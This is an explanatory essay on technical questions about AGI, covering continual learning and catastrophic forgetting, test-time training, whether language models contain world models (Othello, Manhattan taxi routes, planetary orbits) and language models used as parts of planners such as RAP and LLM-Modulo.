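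The zeros depend partly on what Hendrycks and colleagues count as memory. An assistant with a good file of notes could recall an exact sequence a week later, but they treat long contexts and external search as workarounds. They argue that long contexts require too much computation for tasks lasting days or weeks, and that fetching entries from a database can't replace memory that is integrated with everything else the model knows. They suggest a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights.

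They also warn that a system could score 90 in total and still have a form of "amnesia". *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) reanalyzes the scores with averages that don't let strong abilities make up for weak ones. For example, the plain geometric mean of nine perfect scores and one zero is zero.

There seem to be no official scores for newer models. In August 2026, the website of *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5.

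### Catastrophic forgetting

Training a network on new material often makes it much worse at what it learned before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it can happen in a model with only two weights. Suppose the model multiplies each of its two inputs by a weight and adds the results. Both weights start at 0, and the model learns that the input (1, 1) should give 2. Gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights to lower the loss, raises both equally, to 1. The model then learns that the input (1, 0) should give 3. Only the first weight affects this answer, so training raises it to 3 and leaves the second at 1. The old input (1, 1) now gives 4 instead of 2.

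The weights (3, −1) would have given both answers correctly. The model could have stored both facts, but nothing in the second round of training favored keeping the first. Ordinary pretraining avoids this problem by mixing all its material together. A developer can also replay old examples alongside new ones, but has to keep the old examples and use more compute to train on them again.

*Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby et al., 2026) measured forgetting by teaching the language model Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts, one after another. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it cools below −10 °C. The test questions checked whether the model could use a fact as well as repeat it, for instance by asking how to turn solid Zorvathine into a liquid.

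When the training for each fact only repeated one statement in two formats, the final model correctly answered 1% of questions about the first 19 facts. With 24 varied examples per fact, it answered 46% correctly. As a rough comparison, the original model answered 91% correctly, under more lenient grading, when the fact was in its prompt.

In a second experiment, O'Neill and colleagues taught the model one fact and then ten more. Its accuracy on the first fact depended on how it learned the later ones. Accuracy fell to 8 or 9% when the later training used repeated statements, however the model had learned the first fact, but stayed between 44 and 48% when the later training used varied examples.

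Some of the forgotten knowledge was still in the weights. Learning a fact made the model assign a higher probability to a sentence stating it. In 54 cases where the model later failed every question about a fact, it typically kept 69% of that increase. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes similar findings, where retraining only the output layers restored performance on earlier tasks, and suggests that this kind of interference may not be fundamental. It also describes the opposite problem, loss of plasticity, in which earlier learning makes a network worse at learning new things.

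O'Neill and colleagues used small models, and most of the facts contradicted common knowledge, which may make them harder for a model to retain. But the accounts assistant would have to learn far more than twenty things in six months.

### Where the limit comes from

Catastrophic forgetting comes from gradient training rather than from the transformer. The model with two weights has no attention, and O'Neill and colleagues trace the idea to a 1989 study, which predates the transformer. An LSTM or a Mamba model trained on one fact after another would have the same problem.

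In *What Comes After Transformers?* (2026), Zuzanna Stamirowska says that transformers are "naturally ill-suited" to learning from experience. She is chief executive of Pathway, which is developing an alternative architecture. Her complaint is fair when applied to the KV cache, which is normally temporary, but it isn't a reason why a transformer's weights can't change.

Developers also have an economic reason to freeze the weights. When many customers use identical weights, a server can process their requests together. Giving each of a thousand customers a full copy of a model with 7 billion parameters would take about 13,000 GiB. Updating one shared copy would avoid this, but one company's refund rules could then leak to another company or affect the answers it gets. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) contrasts conventional continual learning, in which every user has the same model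 at any given moment, with human learning, which happens separately in each person's brain.

The storage obstacle can be overcome. A method called LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices to each large weight matrix. Two 4,096 × 16 matrices contain 1/128 as many numbers as one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, so each customer's version would take up roughly 0.1 GiB instead of 13 GiB.

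Retesting a model after each update may be a bigger burden than the computing needed for the update. Developers and customers check a particular set of weights with benchmarks, safety reviews and integration tests. Those results may no longer hold once the weights change, so an assistant that changed every night would need some form of testing every night. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that this loss of certification, rather than GPU time, is the main burden of continual learning in deployment.

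The limit therefore comes from both the training method and the way companies run models. Companies would still have reasons to freeze the weights if forgetting were solved, and the results of O'Neill and colleagues suggest that simply training the assistant on each new procedure would work badly even if testing and storage were free.

### Models that update while they read

Test-time training changes some of a model's weights while it processes a text. In Tandon, Dalal and colleagues' *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), the basic rule is

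Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η∇ℓₜ(Wₜ₋₁)

W is the set of weights that change, ℓₜ is the loss on the t-th token, the gradient ∇ℓₜ gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. The model does an ordinary training step on each token it reads. After reading "Aunt Sally" once, it would give "Sally" a higher probability after "Aunt", even without attention.

Doing this with an ordinary model helps only a little, because its training never prepared it for such updates. Tandon and colleagues therefore choose the starting weights W₀ to minimize the average loss during the updates:

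L(W₀) = (1/T) Σₜ ℓₜ(Wₜ₋₁)

Here T is the number of tokens. Each Wₜ₋₁ depends on W₀ through all the earlier updates, so training has to calculate how a change in W₀ would affect every later step. In effect, training makes the model better at learning from a text.

The full version is a transformer with a sliding window of 8,000 tokens. Once every 1,000 tokens, it updates only the weights of the feed-forward networks in the last quarter of its layers. Each of these layers also has a second feed-forward network that doesn't change, to protect what the model learned in pretraining.

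Tandon and colleagues tested test-time training in models with 3 billion parameters, trained on 164 billion tokens. Their model had a slightly lower loss than a transformer with full attention at context lengths up to 128,000 tokens, while Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet fell further behind as the context grew. At 128,000 tokens, the model with test-time training was also 2.7 times faster than full attention. But a model that compresses a long text into its weights is likely to lose some exact details, which average loss may not show.

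This method is closely related to the recurrent layers already in use. Suppose the changing weights are a table S that should return the value v for the key k. The squared error ½‖Sk − v‖² has the gradient (Sk − v)kᵀ, so one gradient descent step of size β adds β(v − Sk)kᵀ to the table, which is the delta rule. Kimi K3 and the Qwen3.8 models use gated versions of this rule, so they already do a simple kind of test-time training.

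Google's Titans (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) stores memories in a small neural network instead of a table. It also uses attention over a limited window as short-term memory, and a set of fixed learned vectors for knowledge about the task. The network changes most when an input is surprising, that is, when it produces a large gradient. Part of each update carries over to the next. If half carries over, an update of size 8 adds 4, 2 and 1 to the following three. This is meant to help the network remember what comes just after a surprise, although the carried-over part mostly reinforces the surprising input itself. Behrouz and colleagues report that Titans handles contexts of more than 2 million tokens and beats transformers with the same attention window. However, *Titans Revisited* (2025) notes that they published no code and left several design choices unclear, which made the results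 hard to reproduce.

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea by describing a whole model as a set of learning problems nested inside one another. Its module, HOPE, combines a network that modifies itself with a series of memories that update at different rates. For the accounts assistant, a fast memory might hold today's invoices and a slow one the refund policy. The paper describes its results on continual learning as promising.

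Work in 2026 has made the method easier to add to existing models. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026) updates part of a pretrained transformer's existing feed-forward networks. *Select-TTT* (October 2026) makes these updates selective, depending on the query.

However, most of these designs don't give the accounts assistant a lasting memory. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) distinguishes fast weights, which store information about one text, from slow weights, which are learned in pretraining and stay fixed during use. In the comparison of eight methods on Qwen3-8B, in-place test-time training reset its changes after every input, and performance on the three tasks stayed flat or got worse.

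*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does make lasting changes during deployment. It stores an agent's attempts at tasks and trains the weights on them in the background, using each attempt several times. On one adversarial task, this helped more with later tasks than in-context learning did, and caused less forgetting. This is only one task, but the result is closer to what an employer would want than a good score on one long text.

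If such methods succeed, the transformer could still be part of the first AGI, since Tandon and colleagues changed only its feed-forward networks. Whether it would still be a transformer in the strict sense is debatable, because in their model information from far back in the sequence reaches later tokens mostly through the changing weights.

### Byrnes's argument about imitation

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) that a frozen model can't acquire real continual learning by imitating people who have it. He uses "real continual learning" to mean gaining new ways of understanding the world, not just keeping track of more facts. His examples are AlphaZero playing a million games against itself and a person spending 20 years in a career.

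Byrnes's main example is a program that learns to play the Atari game Breakout. It starts with random moves and improves over a million steps by changing its weights. A transformer learns to predict the program's next move from a record of this process, and a developer then freezes the transformer's weights. The transformer may play as well as the program did at any stage in the record. Byrnes predicts that it won't keep improving for another 10 million moves and discover strategies that aren't in the record.

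To imitate a program that learns, the transformer would have to simulate millions of updates to another network, each building on the last, without changing its own weights. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could find and run the program's learning algorithm, but Byrnes argues that the only practical way for a real one to get the result of millions of learning steps is to carry them out.

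In a second thought experiment, which concerns language models more directly, a developer trains a model on text with no trace of linear algebra and then puts a linear algebra textbook in its context. Byrnes predicts that the model couldn't answer difficult questions that go beyond the book. To understand eigenvectors it must first understand matrices, and a single pass has too few layers to build one new concept on another. Writing notes doesn't help, in his view, because the model reads them with the same weights and understands them no better than the book. A human student's brain changes over weeks of study, so the same sentence makes more sense later.

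Byrnes admits that a model could in theory carry out any computation by writing out the steps, as the theorems on chain of thought suggest. His claim is about what a model can do in practice, and he doesn't conclude that language models can't lead to superintelligence.

### Reinforcement learning, notes and retraining

One reader objected that current language models aren't just imitators, because they also go through reinforcement learning, in which they try things, receive rewards and change their weights, as AlphaZero did. This is a good objection to calling today's models imitators, and Byrnes conceded that he had mixed several claims together. But developers normally freeze the weights once this training is over, so the objection doesn't show that learning continues after deployment. Reinforcement learning is still a suitable process for such learning, and a developer could leave it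 running, as Fallah and colleagues do on a small scale.

Other readers defended learning in context because a chain of thought gets around the limit on depth. One reader argued that the KV cache works much like updated weights, and that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations it can quickly understand. The same reader doubted that automating AI research would require many new concepts, since models already know so much from pretraining.

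That last point applies even more to the accounts assistant. It has to learn new facts about familiar things, such as refund limits and duplicate invoices, and a good set of notes might cover most of those facts. Byrnes's argument matters more for an AI meant to found a new field of science.

A third reply combines context with retraining. The assistant could work from its context and notes for several months. One reader estimated that 10 million tokens is about a year of speech for someone who talks as much as a teacher. The developer could then train the next model on the assistant's successful work. Byrnes agrees that such a loop could count as continual learning if it worked, but the learning would come from the code that retrains the weights, not from imitation. He doubts that language models could gain new concepts this way without outside help.

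In March 2026, Byrnes supported his view partly by saying that mathematicians seemed to agree that language models had produced no useful new concepts. AI has since proved major results, such as the exponent of matrix multiplication, which weakens this evidence. Those proofs don't settle the matter, though, because a proof can be new without needing many new concepts that build on one another, and outsiders don't know whether the systems' weights changed during the work. A more direct test, which nobody had tried when Byrnes wrote, would be to train a model without linear algebra and then give it the textbook.

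## Whether language models contain a model of the world

Suppose that in a story Mary picks up a football in the garden and walks into the kitchen, and the next sentence begins "The football is now in the". A good language model gives "kitchen" a high probability, although the text never mentions the football moving there. Many researchers argue that predicting text well requires representing what the text is about. Text describes people, objects and events, so a model that keeps track of them should have a lower loss than one that tracks only words. If so, training on enough text would produce a world model without anyone designing it.

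The opposing view is that surface regularities can be enough, without a model of the world. In this story, "kitchen" is also the last place mentioned, so a model that always repeated the last place would be right. It would be wrong if Mary had dropped the ball before leaving the garden. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes this view as the idea that a model may memorize a long list of correlations that don't reflect the process that produced the text. Such correlations can fail in situations unlike the training data.

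*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proved a precise version of the argument from prediction for worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules, such as board games. If a model allows exactly the legal next tokens after every legal sequence, it also allows exactly the legal sequences of any length, so it has recovered the rules.

A model can, however, score almost perfectly on suggesting legal moves without any information about the board. In a hypothetical version of Connect Four with 7 columns and 1,000 rows, players drop disks until the board is full. A model that ignores the board and gives every column a probability of 1/7 makes an illegal suggestion only when a column is full. More than 99% of positions have no full column, so the model scores over 99%.

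### Three kinds of evidence

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that researchers use "world model" in several senses. Most experiments on language models test for a representation of the current state, such as where a football is now. This is weaker than a model that predicts how the state will change.

One way to find such a representation is to decode it with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a fact, such as the football's location, from a model's internal vectors. The model stays unchanged while the probe is trained. But the model may never use the information the probe finds, and a powerful probe may compute the answer itself.

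An intervention tests whether the model uses the information. Researchers alter the vectors until the probe decodes a different state, then check whether the model's output changes to match. They can also test the model in unfamiliar situations, where correlations from the training data are less likely to help.

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) proposes criteria for whether a network uses a world model. Its example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose network turns camera images into motor commands. The network uses a world model if its computation passes through a simplified state, such as the robot's position on a floor plan. The criteria also require that this state not be a trivial consequence of the data or the task. If the input already gave the robot's position, finding that position inside the network would be weak evidence of a world model.

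### Othello from lists of moves

Othello is a two-player game on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change color. Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or the board. Each of the 60 playable squares had its own token.

Othello-GPT was trained on 20 million random legal games of Othello. Its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. To rule out memorization, Li and colleagues trained another model on data that left out every game beginning with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. That model's error rate was 0.02%.

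A two-layer probe read whether each square was black, white or empty with an error rate as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the vector's entries, never got below 20%. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that linear probes did poorly because the model represents discs as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move, so the color that counts as "mine" switches every turn. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were up to 99.6% accurate.

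Li and colleagues then changed the vectors so that the probe's output changed for one square. They counted as errors any legal moves on the altered board that the model failed to predict and any illegal moves that it predicted. The average number of errors fell from 2.68 without the intervention to 0.12 with it. On boards that can't occur in legal play, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The model can't have memorized what to do on such boards, so this is strong evidence that it uses its representation of the board to choose moves. Nanda and colleagues got similar results just by adding a vector for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at each layer.

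### A board built from local rules

An ordinary program would update the board after each move. The transformer has only eight layers, too few for up to 60 successive updates, so it must compute the board in some other way. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one rule that earlier researchers found in a single neuron, one of the numbers in a feed-forward network's expanded vector. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This is often right, but the move may have captured discs in another direction instead. Other parts of the network then have to correct the mistake.

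Singh and colleagues looked for such rules systematically, using decision trees that use up to four yes-or-no questions about the board. The trees explained 913 of the 2,048 neurons in the sixth layer well. Disabling the neurons for one pattern of discs affected a move more when that pattern made it legal than when another pattern did. For squares away from the center, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases when that pattern made the move legal, compared with 0.8% when the other pattern did. The neurons therefore work as the rules describe, but other mechanisms usually make up for their loss.

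The model doesn't always need the full board to find the legal moves, either. Nanda and colleagues found that, from the middle of the game onward, it often gets all the legal moves right in an earlier layer than it gets the complete board right. It may be using shortcuts that work when few squares are empty.

These findings are consistent with the intervention results, because the model computes its representation of the board partly through these local rules. But they make it less likely that the model has learned a short general procedure like the one in a rule book. A large collection of local rules can also have gaps that show up only in unusual positions.

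### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues tested for such gaps with a transformer trained to give directions in Manhattan. They generated routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides, using a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence lists the origin, the destination and a series of directions such as "north" and "east".

The model trained on shortest paths did very well on ordinary tests. For new pairs of start and end points, 97% of its routes were the shortest possible. Nearly all its predicted turns were legal, and a probe could read the current intersection from its vectors 91% of the time.

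Vafa and colleagues then checked whether the model treated places consistently. Two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination should allow the same continuations. The model scored 0.10 out of 1 on this test. It also found 20% of the continuations that should be possible from one place but not from another. A model trained on random walks through the city scored 0.50 and 100% on the same two tests.

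The map that best fitted the random-walk model's routes included streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. A map drawn from correct routes with random errors added at the model's error rate was much closer to the real one, so the model's mistakes weren't just random.

In the last test, a program sometimes replaced the model's chosen turn with a random legal one, and the model had to continue from there. The table gives the share of routes that were still valid.

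| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% of turns | 50% of turns | 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest paths with altered street lengths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The shortest-path training routes averaged about 40 tokens. At that length, replacing 1% of turns affects roughly a third of routes. The share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points, so the model seems to have failed on most routes with even one detour.

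The design of the experiment may explain part of the failure. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) repeated the taxi test with 48 narrow layers instead of 12 and got much better results, while wider layers hardly helped. This fits the theory that state tracking needs depth. The paper also avoided test routes that required longer planning than the training routes, because a failure to plan can look like an error in the model's map.

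Depth can't be the whole explanation, however. The models in the table's last two rows both had 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, yet only the random-walk model could handle detours. It had about three times as many training tokens, but the variety of its routes probably mattered more, because a model trained only on efficient routes rarely learns what to do after a wrong turn.

Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast in Othello. The model trained on random games produced nearly perfect games despite forced detours, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately.

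### Planetary orbits

Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them by gravity, so accurate prediction doesn't require the explanation. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer would still learn Newton's mechanics from orbits. They trained a model with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, 20 billion tokens in all. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

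They then trained the model further to output the force on a planet. Newton's law is

F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. With 1% of the true forces in our own solar system as training data, the model predicted the rest poorly. In a larger experiment, a program searched for the formula that best fitted the model's predicted forces. It found a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't involve distance at all. A simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

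This comparison puts the transformer at a disadvantage. The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but the model can't infer that mass from positions, because it has almost no effect on the planet's path around a much heavier sun. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by including two true forces from each test system in the training data. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, which can be inferred from the bodies' motions. The forces that model predicted fitted another wrong formula, F ∝ m₁/eʳ.

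*From Kepler to Newton* (2026), which investigates what built-in assumptions would help a transformer find the law, describes the reason for the failure as still unclear. Training on only one task may be part of the reason. In *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025) proved that networks that favor simple functions can recover the hidden variables behind their data when trained on many tasks. Before the force experiments, the orbit model was trained only to predict positions, and an accurate description of ellipses was enough for that.

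Vafa and colleagues found something similar in Othello. When they trained a model further to output the whole board, it often got squares wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged. The model seems to have learned mainly what its original task required, but that knowledge was still useful for other tasks. A transformer that had first learned to predict moves correctly identified which color had more discs 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that hadn't.

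LSTMs, Mamba and two other recurrent designs also generalized poorly in the Othello tests, so the problem isn't specific to attention. The transformer did consistently worse than all four on a simpler problem, tracking a position on a short line, which agrees with the theory about fixed depth.

### What a capable agent must encode

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to reach a wide range of multi-step goals must encode a predictive model of its environment.

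Let P be the probability that a given action in one state leads to a certain other state. A goal of depth n is a series of up to n subgoals, or a choice between several such series. Suppose that for every goal up to this depth, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Then someone who only sets goals and observes the agent's choices can calculate an estimate P̂ that satisfies

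|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 for goals of depth 51 and 0.011 for goals of depth 5,001.

The proof gives the agent a choice between two goals that can't both be achieved. Suppose a robot will try a sticky door 50 times. It can bet that the door will open at most 20 times or that it will open more than 20 times, and its first action shows which bet it has chosen. A competent robot picks the more likely outcome. We can then raise the threshold until the robot changes its bet, which shows roughly how often the door opens.

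The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states and fixed rules, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and has at least two actions. The agent must observe the whole state and always make the same choice in the same circumstances. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes these last two assumptions and requires less generality from the agent.

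The goals must also involve more than one step. Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent pursues only immediate results, its choices may contain no information about P. But the agent doesn't have to be good at everything. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the average error of the recovered model fell as the agents learned to reach goals with more steps, even though they failed completely at some goals.

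The theorem doesn't show how the agent stores the model, because the estimate depends only on the agent's behavior. An explicit map, a set of local rules and a table of correct actions would all give the same estimate if they led to the same choices. The theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan, and it applies equally to LSTMs and transformers.

The taxi results are consistent with the theorem. In a street network, each turn always leads to the same place, so P is 0 or 1 and the maximum error is zero. An agent that met the theorem's conditions in Manhattan would therefore have to encode the exact map. The model trained on shortest paths doesn't meet those conditions, since it gets lost after a detour.

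Richens and colleagues see their result as a reason to build explicit world models, as Yann LeCun and others propose. But it could equally support the conclusion that a transformer trained to reach enough goals will acquire a world model without anyone building one. The theorem doesn't guarantee that today's language models have world models, because they observe only part of a changing world and don't succeed reliably at every kind of goal.

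### Evidence from large language models

Large models can also solve problems without being consistent. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues gave eight language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But when two sets of clues left the same seating plans possible, it often gave different answers about which further statements could be true, and it scored 0.21 out of 1 on consistency.

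In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied the internals of pretrained models with up to 70 billion parameters. The model reads a text that describes the contents of seven boxes, lists changes such as "Remove the jar from Box 2", and ends with "Box 1 contains the". If the model kept a running record of the boxes' contents, its vector at the last word should show where every object is.

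In the main tests, on CodeLlama-13B, probes for the location of every mentioned object were less than 30% accurate, compared with about 12% for guessing. Probes for whether an object was in the box in question were nearly 90% accurate, compared with about 50% for guessing. The model seems to collect the relevant information only once the text has specified which box matters. It also combines the changes in parallel instead of applying them one after another in successive layers.

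When an object is removed from a box, the models attach a tag that suppresses the object everywhere, not just in that box. This could cause a mistake if the object later turns up in another box. Tang and colleagues used this mechanism to predict several kinds of error, confirmed that the models make them, and partly corrected them by canceling the tag.

*Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (Liu, 2026) shows how much the result can depend on the probe. Liu used Qwen2.5-7B and stories in which people carry objects between rooms. A linear probe located objects correctly 42% of the time. Another decoder extracted where each person was and who held each object, carried this information from sentence to sentence, and applied a fixed rule that a held object is wherever its holder is. It was 98.1% accurate, but only 46.2% accurate without the part that carried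 information between sentences.

The decoder's high score shows that Qwen's vectors contain clear information about what happens in each sentence, but not that Qwen keeps a record of every object, because the decoder did much of the tracking itself. This agrees with the findings of Tang and colleagues, because a transformer can often retrieve past events instead of tracking them. Mozer and colleagues note that people don't track every possibility either, and rely on shortcuts such as imagining one typical case.

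### From small models to large ones

The Othello experiments show that next-token prediction can produce a representation of the world that a model uses. The taxi and orbit experiments show that nearly perfect prediction doesn't guarantee a coherent representation. Both conclusions should hold for large models, because they concern the training objective. But the experiments used small models, so they are much weaker evidence about how coherent a large model's knowledge is.

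Large models train on far more varied data, and variety made the biggest difference in the taxi and Othello tests. In this respect they probably resemble the random-walk model more than the shortest-path one, except on subjects their training text covers narrowly. They can also learn Newton's law from textbooks instead of having to infer it from positions.

Language models that can state a law of physics don't always apply it. Vafa and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions at 450 times and the size of the force on it at 10 of them, without saying that these numbers were forces. Most of the models' predictions of the force at the other times were poor. The test covered only five solar systems, and these models are now well over a year old.

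The 2026 studies by Tang and colleagues and by Liu also used older open models. The weights of GPT-6 Astra and Claude are secret, so outsiders can't run probes or interventions on them and can only study their behavior. Astra's results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 are hard to explain by memorized correlations alone, but they could come from either a coherent model of each game or a large set of useful heuristics. The taxi model also looked excellent before researchers tested it with a blocked street.

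## Language models as parts of a planner

A planner comes up with possible actions, predicts their results, compares those results and picks a course of action. A language model can do one or more of these jobs while ordinary programs do the rest, and some recent models do all of them in a single response.

### Five jobs for a language model

Suppose a truck has to take a package from Paris to London.

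| Job | What the model might produce | Why use a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Propose actions | "Load the package", "drive to Calais" | It leaves out most of the useless actions |
| Predict their results | "The truck is in Calais with the package on board" | Text describes the effects of many actions for which nobody has written a simulator |
| Score states | A higher score for Calais than for Lyon | It can rate unfinished plans where no formula exists |
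| Translate the goal into a formal language | A statement that the package must be in London | People can give the goal in ordinary words |
| Write a simulator as code | A program that updates the truck's position | The program is fast and gives the same answer every time |

Good proposals shrink the search. If 20 actions are possible at each step, there are 64 million sequences of six actions. If the model narrows the choice to three at each step, only 729 sequences remain. But if the right action isn't among the three, the search can't find it.

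The evidence that language models have a coherent model of the world is mixed, and their predictions get less reliable as plans get longer because small errors add up. If each predicted step is right 98% of the time, independently of the others, all 20 steps of a plan will be right only about 67% of the time.

The usual formal language is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A PDDL file lists the objects, the starting situation, the goal, and each action's requirements and effects. Driving a truck, for example, requires a road from its current city to the next one, and changes the truck's location. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) cites systems in which a language model writes the PDDL problem and a conventional planner solves it. The planner does all the searching, but if the model mistranslates the goal, the plan will correctly solve a problem the user didn't pose.

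A model can score states one by one, or it can write a scoring function once that a search program then uses thousands of times. *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2026) tested the second approach on 180 tasks. With functions by Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash, the planner solved 148. The quality of the function greatly affected how much searching the planner did. In solved runs, it typically examined 4,686 possibilities with Gemini 3 Flash's functions and 45,294 with those of the older Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 did badly because their code for five of the six kinds of task didn't run.

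All five jobs take text as input and produce text or code, so one model can do several of them, and a developer can replace one part without retraining the others. People can also read the plan before a machine carries it out, though it may not show how the model arrived at it.

### Tree search with one model in several roles

*Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called RAP, for Reasoning via Planning. A single language model suggests actions, predicts the resulting states and helps score them. A conventional algorithm, Monte Carlo tree search, decides which possibilities to explore.

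One of their tests was Blocksworld, in which a hand moves blocks one at a time and can only pick up a block with nothing on it. Suppose an orange block sits on a red one, and a blue block stands beside them on the table. The goal is a tower with red on blue and blue on orange.

The two legal first moves are taking orange off red and picking up blue. The right plan takes six moves: take orange off red, put it on the table, pick up blue, stack it on orange, pick up red, and stack it on blue. Starting by picking up blue and stacking it on orange achieves half the goal in two moves, but it leaves red at the bottom of the pile, so the tower has to be taken apart again.

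The search builds a tree in which each node is a predicted state and each branch is an action. It works in rounds. A round starts at the root and repeatedly follows the action a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + w √(ln N(s) / N(c(s, a)))

Q(s, a) is the current estimate of the future reward for taking action a in state s. N(s) counts earlier visits to s, and N(c(s, a)) counts visits to the state that a leads to. The weight w controls how strongly the search favors actions it has rarely tried.

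Suppose that after ten rounds the search has picked up blue eight times, with an estimated reward of 0.6, and taken orange off red twice, with an estimate of 0.5. With w = 1, picking up blue scores 0.6 + √(2.30/8), or about 1.14. Taking orange off scores 0.5 + √(2.30/2), or about 1.57, so the search tries it next despite its lower estimate.

When the round reaches a leaf of the tree, the program adds a node for each candidate action, and the language model predicts the state each action leads to. The program continues from there, always taking the action with the highest immediate reward, until it reaches the goal or a depth limit. It then uses the collected rewards to update Q for every action on the path.

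In Blocksworld, the reward combines the probability the language model gives the action with the number of goal conditions the predicted state meets, and adds a very large bonus if the state meets them all. In the example, the tempting branch earns credit after two moves, while the right one takes four. But once a round completes the tower, the bonus raises the estimate for taking orange off red.

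Systems differ in what they score. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) contrasts RAP, which scores the current state and action, with ReST-MCTS*, which scores all the reasoning so far.

Hao and colleagues used LLaMA-33B, a model from Meta with 33 billion parameters, and grouped the problems by the number of moves they need.

| Method | 2 moves | 4 moves | 6 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B, one plan | 17% | 2% | 0% |
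| LLaMA-33B, any of ten plans correct | 23% | 7% | 0% |
| GPT-4, one plan | 50% | 63% | 40% |
| LLaMA-33B with RAP, 10 rounds | 100% | 86% | 26% |
| LLaMA-33B with RAP, 20 rounds | 100% | 88% | 42% |

RAP with 20 rounds solved 64% of the 201 problems, and GPT-4 solved 48%. This was an impressive result for RAP's much weaker language model, but a program helped it by working out the legal moves from the rules of Blocksworld and comparing each predicted state with the goal. The other methods had to avoid illegal moves on their own.

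On grade-school math problems, where the program couldn't supply legal moves, the advantage was much smaller. RAP with ten rounds got 48.6% right, and a majority vote over ten ordinary chains of thought got 46.8%. Combining the answers from the same ten rounds raised RAP's score to 51.6%. But a round can require many calls to the model, so the gap might disappear if both methods used equal compute.

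Long plans also remained difficult with search. With the larger Llama-2 70B and examples drawn from problems of any length, RAP solved 51% of a bigger Blocksworld set, compared with 5% for chain of thought. But it solved only 9% of the problems that needed 12 moves.

### Kambhampati's case for an external checker

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, argues against relying on language models for the final check on whether a plan works. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), he and his colleagues claim that the models can't plan by themselves but are useful sources of approximate knowledge and candidate plans.

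The LLM-Modulo framework connects a language model to external checkers. Suppose the model proposes to pick up the blue block, stack it on the orange block and then pick up the red block. A checker simulates the moves, rejects the third because the orange block is still on top of the red one, and sends back the error. The model then proposes another plan. A sound checker accepts only valid plans, so any plan it accepts will work if its description of the world is correct. However, the model may never propose a valid plan.

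The argument depends on the difference between knowing what plans usually look like and producing one that can be executed. A model trained on a lot of text about construction can list the usual stages of building a house. But an executable plan also has to make the stages fit together, because one step can undo what another needs, as stacking blue too early does. According to *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025), many reported successes avoided this difficulty, either because the tasks had parts that didn't interfere with each other or because a person kept prompting until the plan looked right.

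*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) cites earlier work in which models' critiques of their own plans made the plans worse, while sound external checkers made them better.

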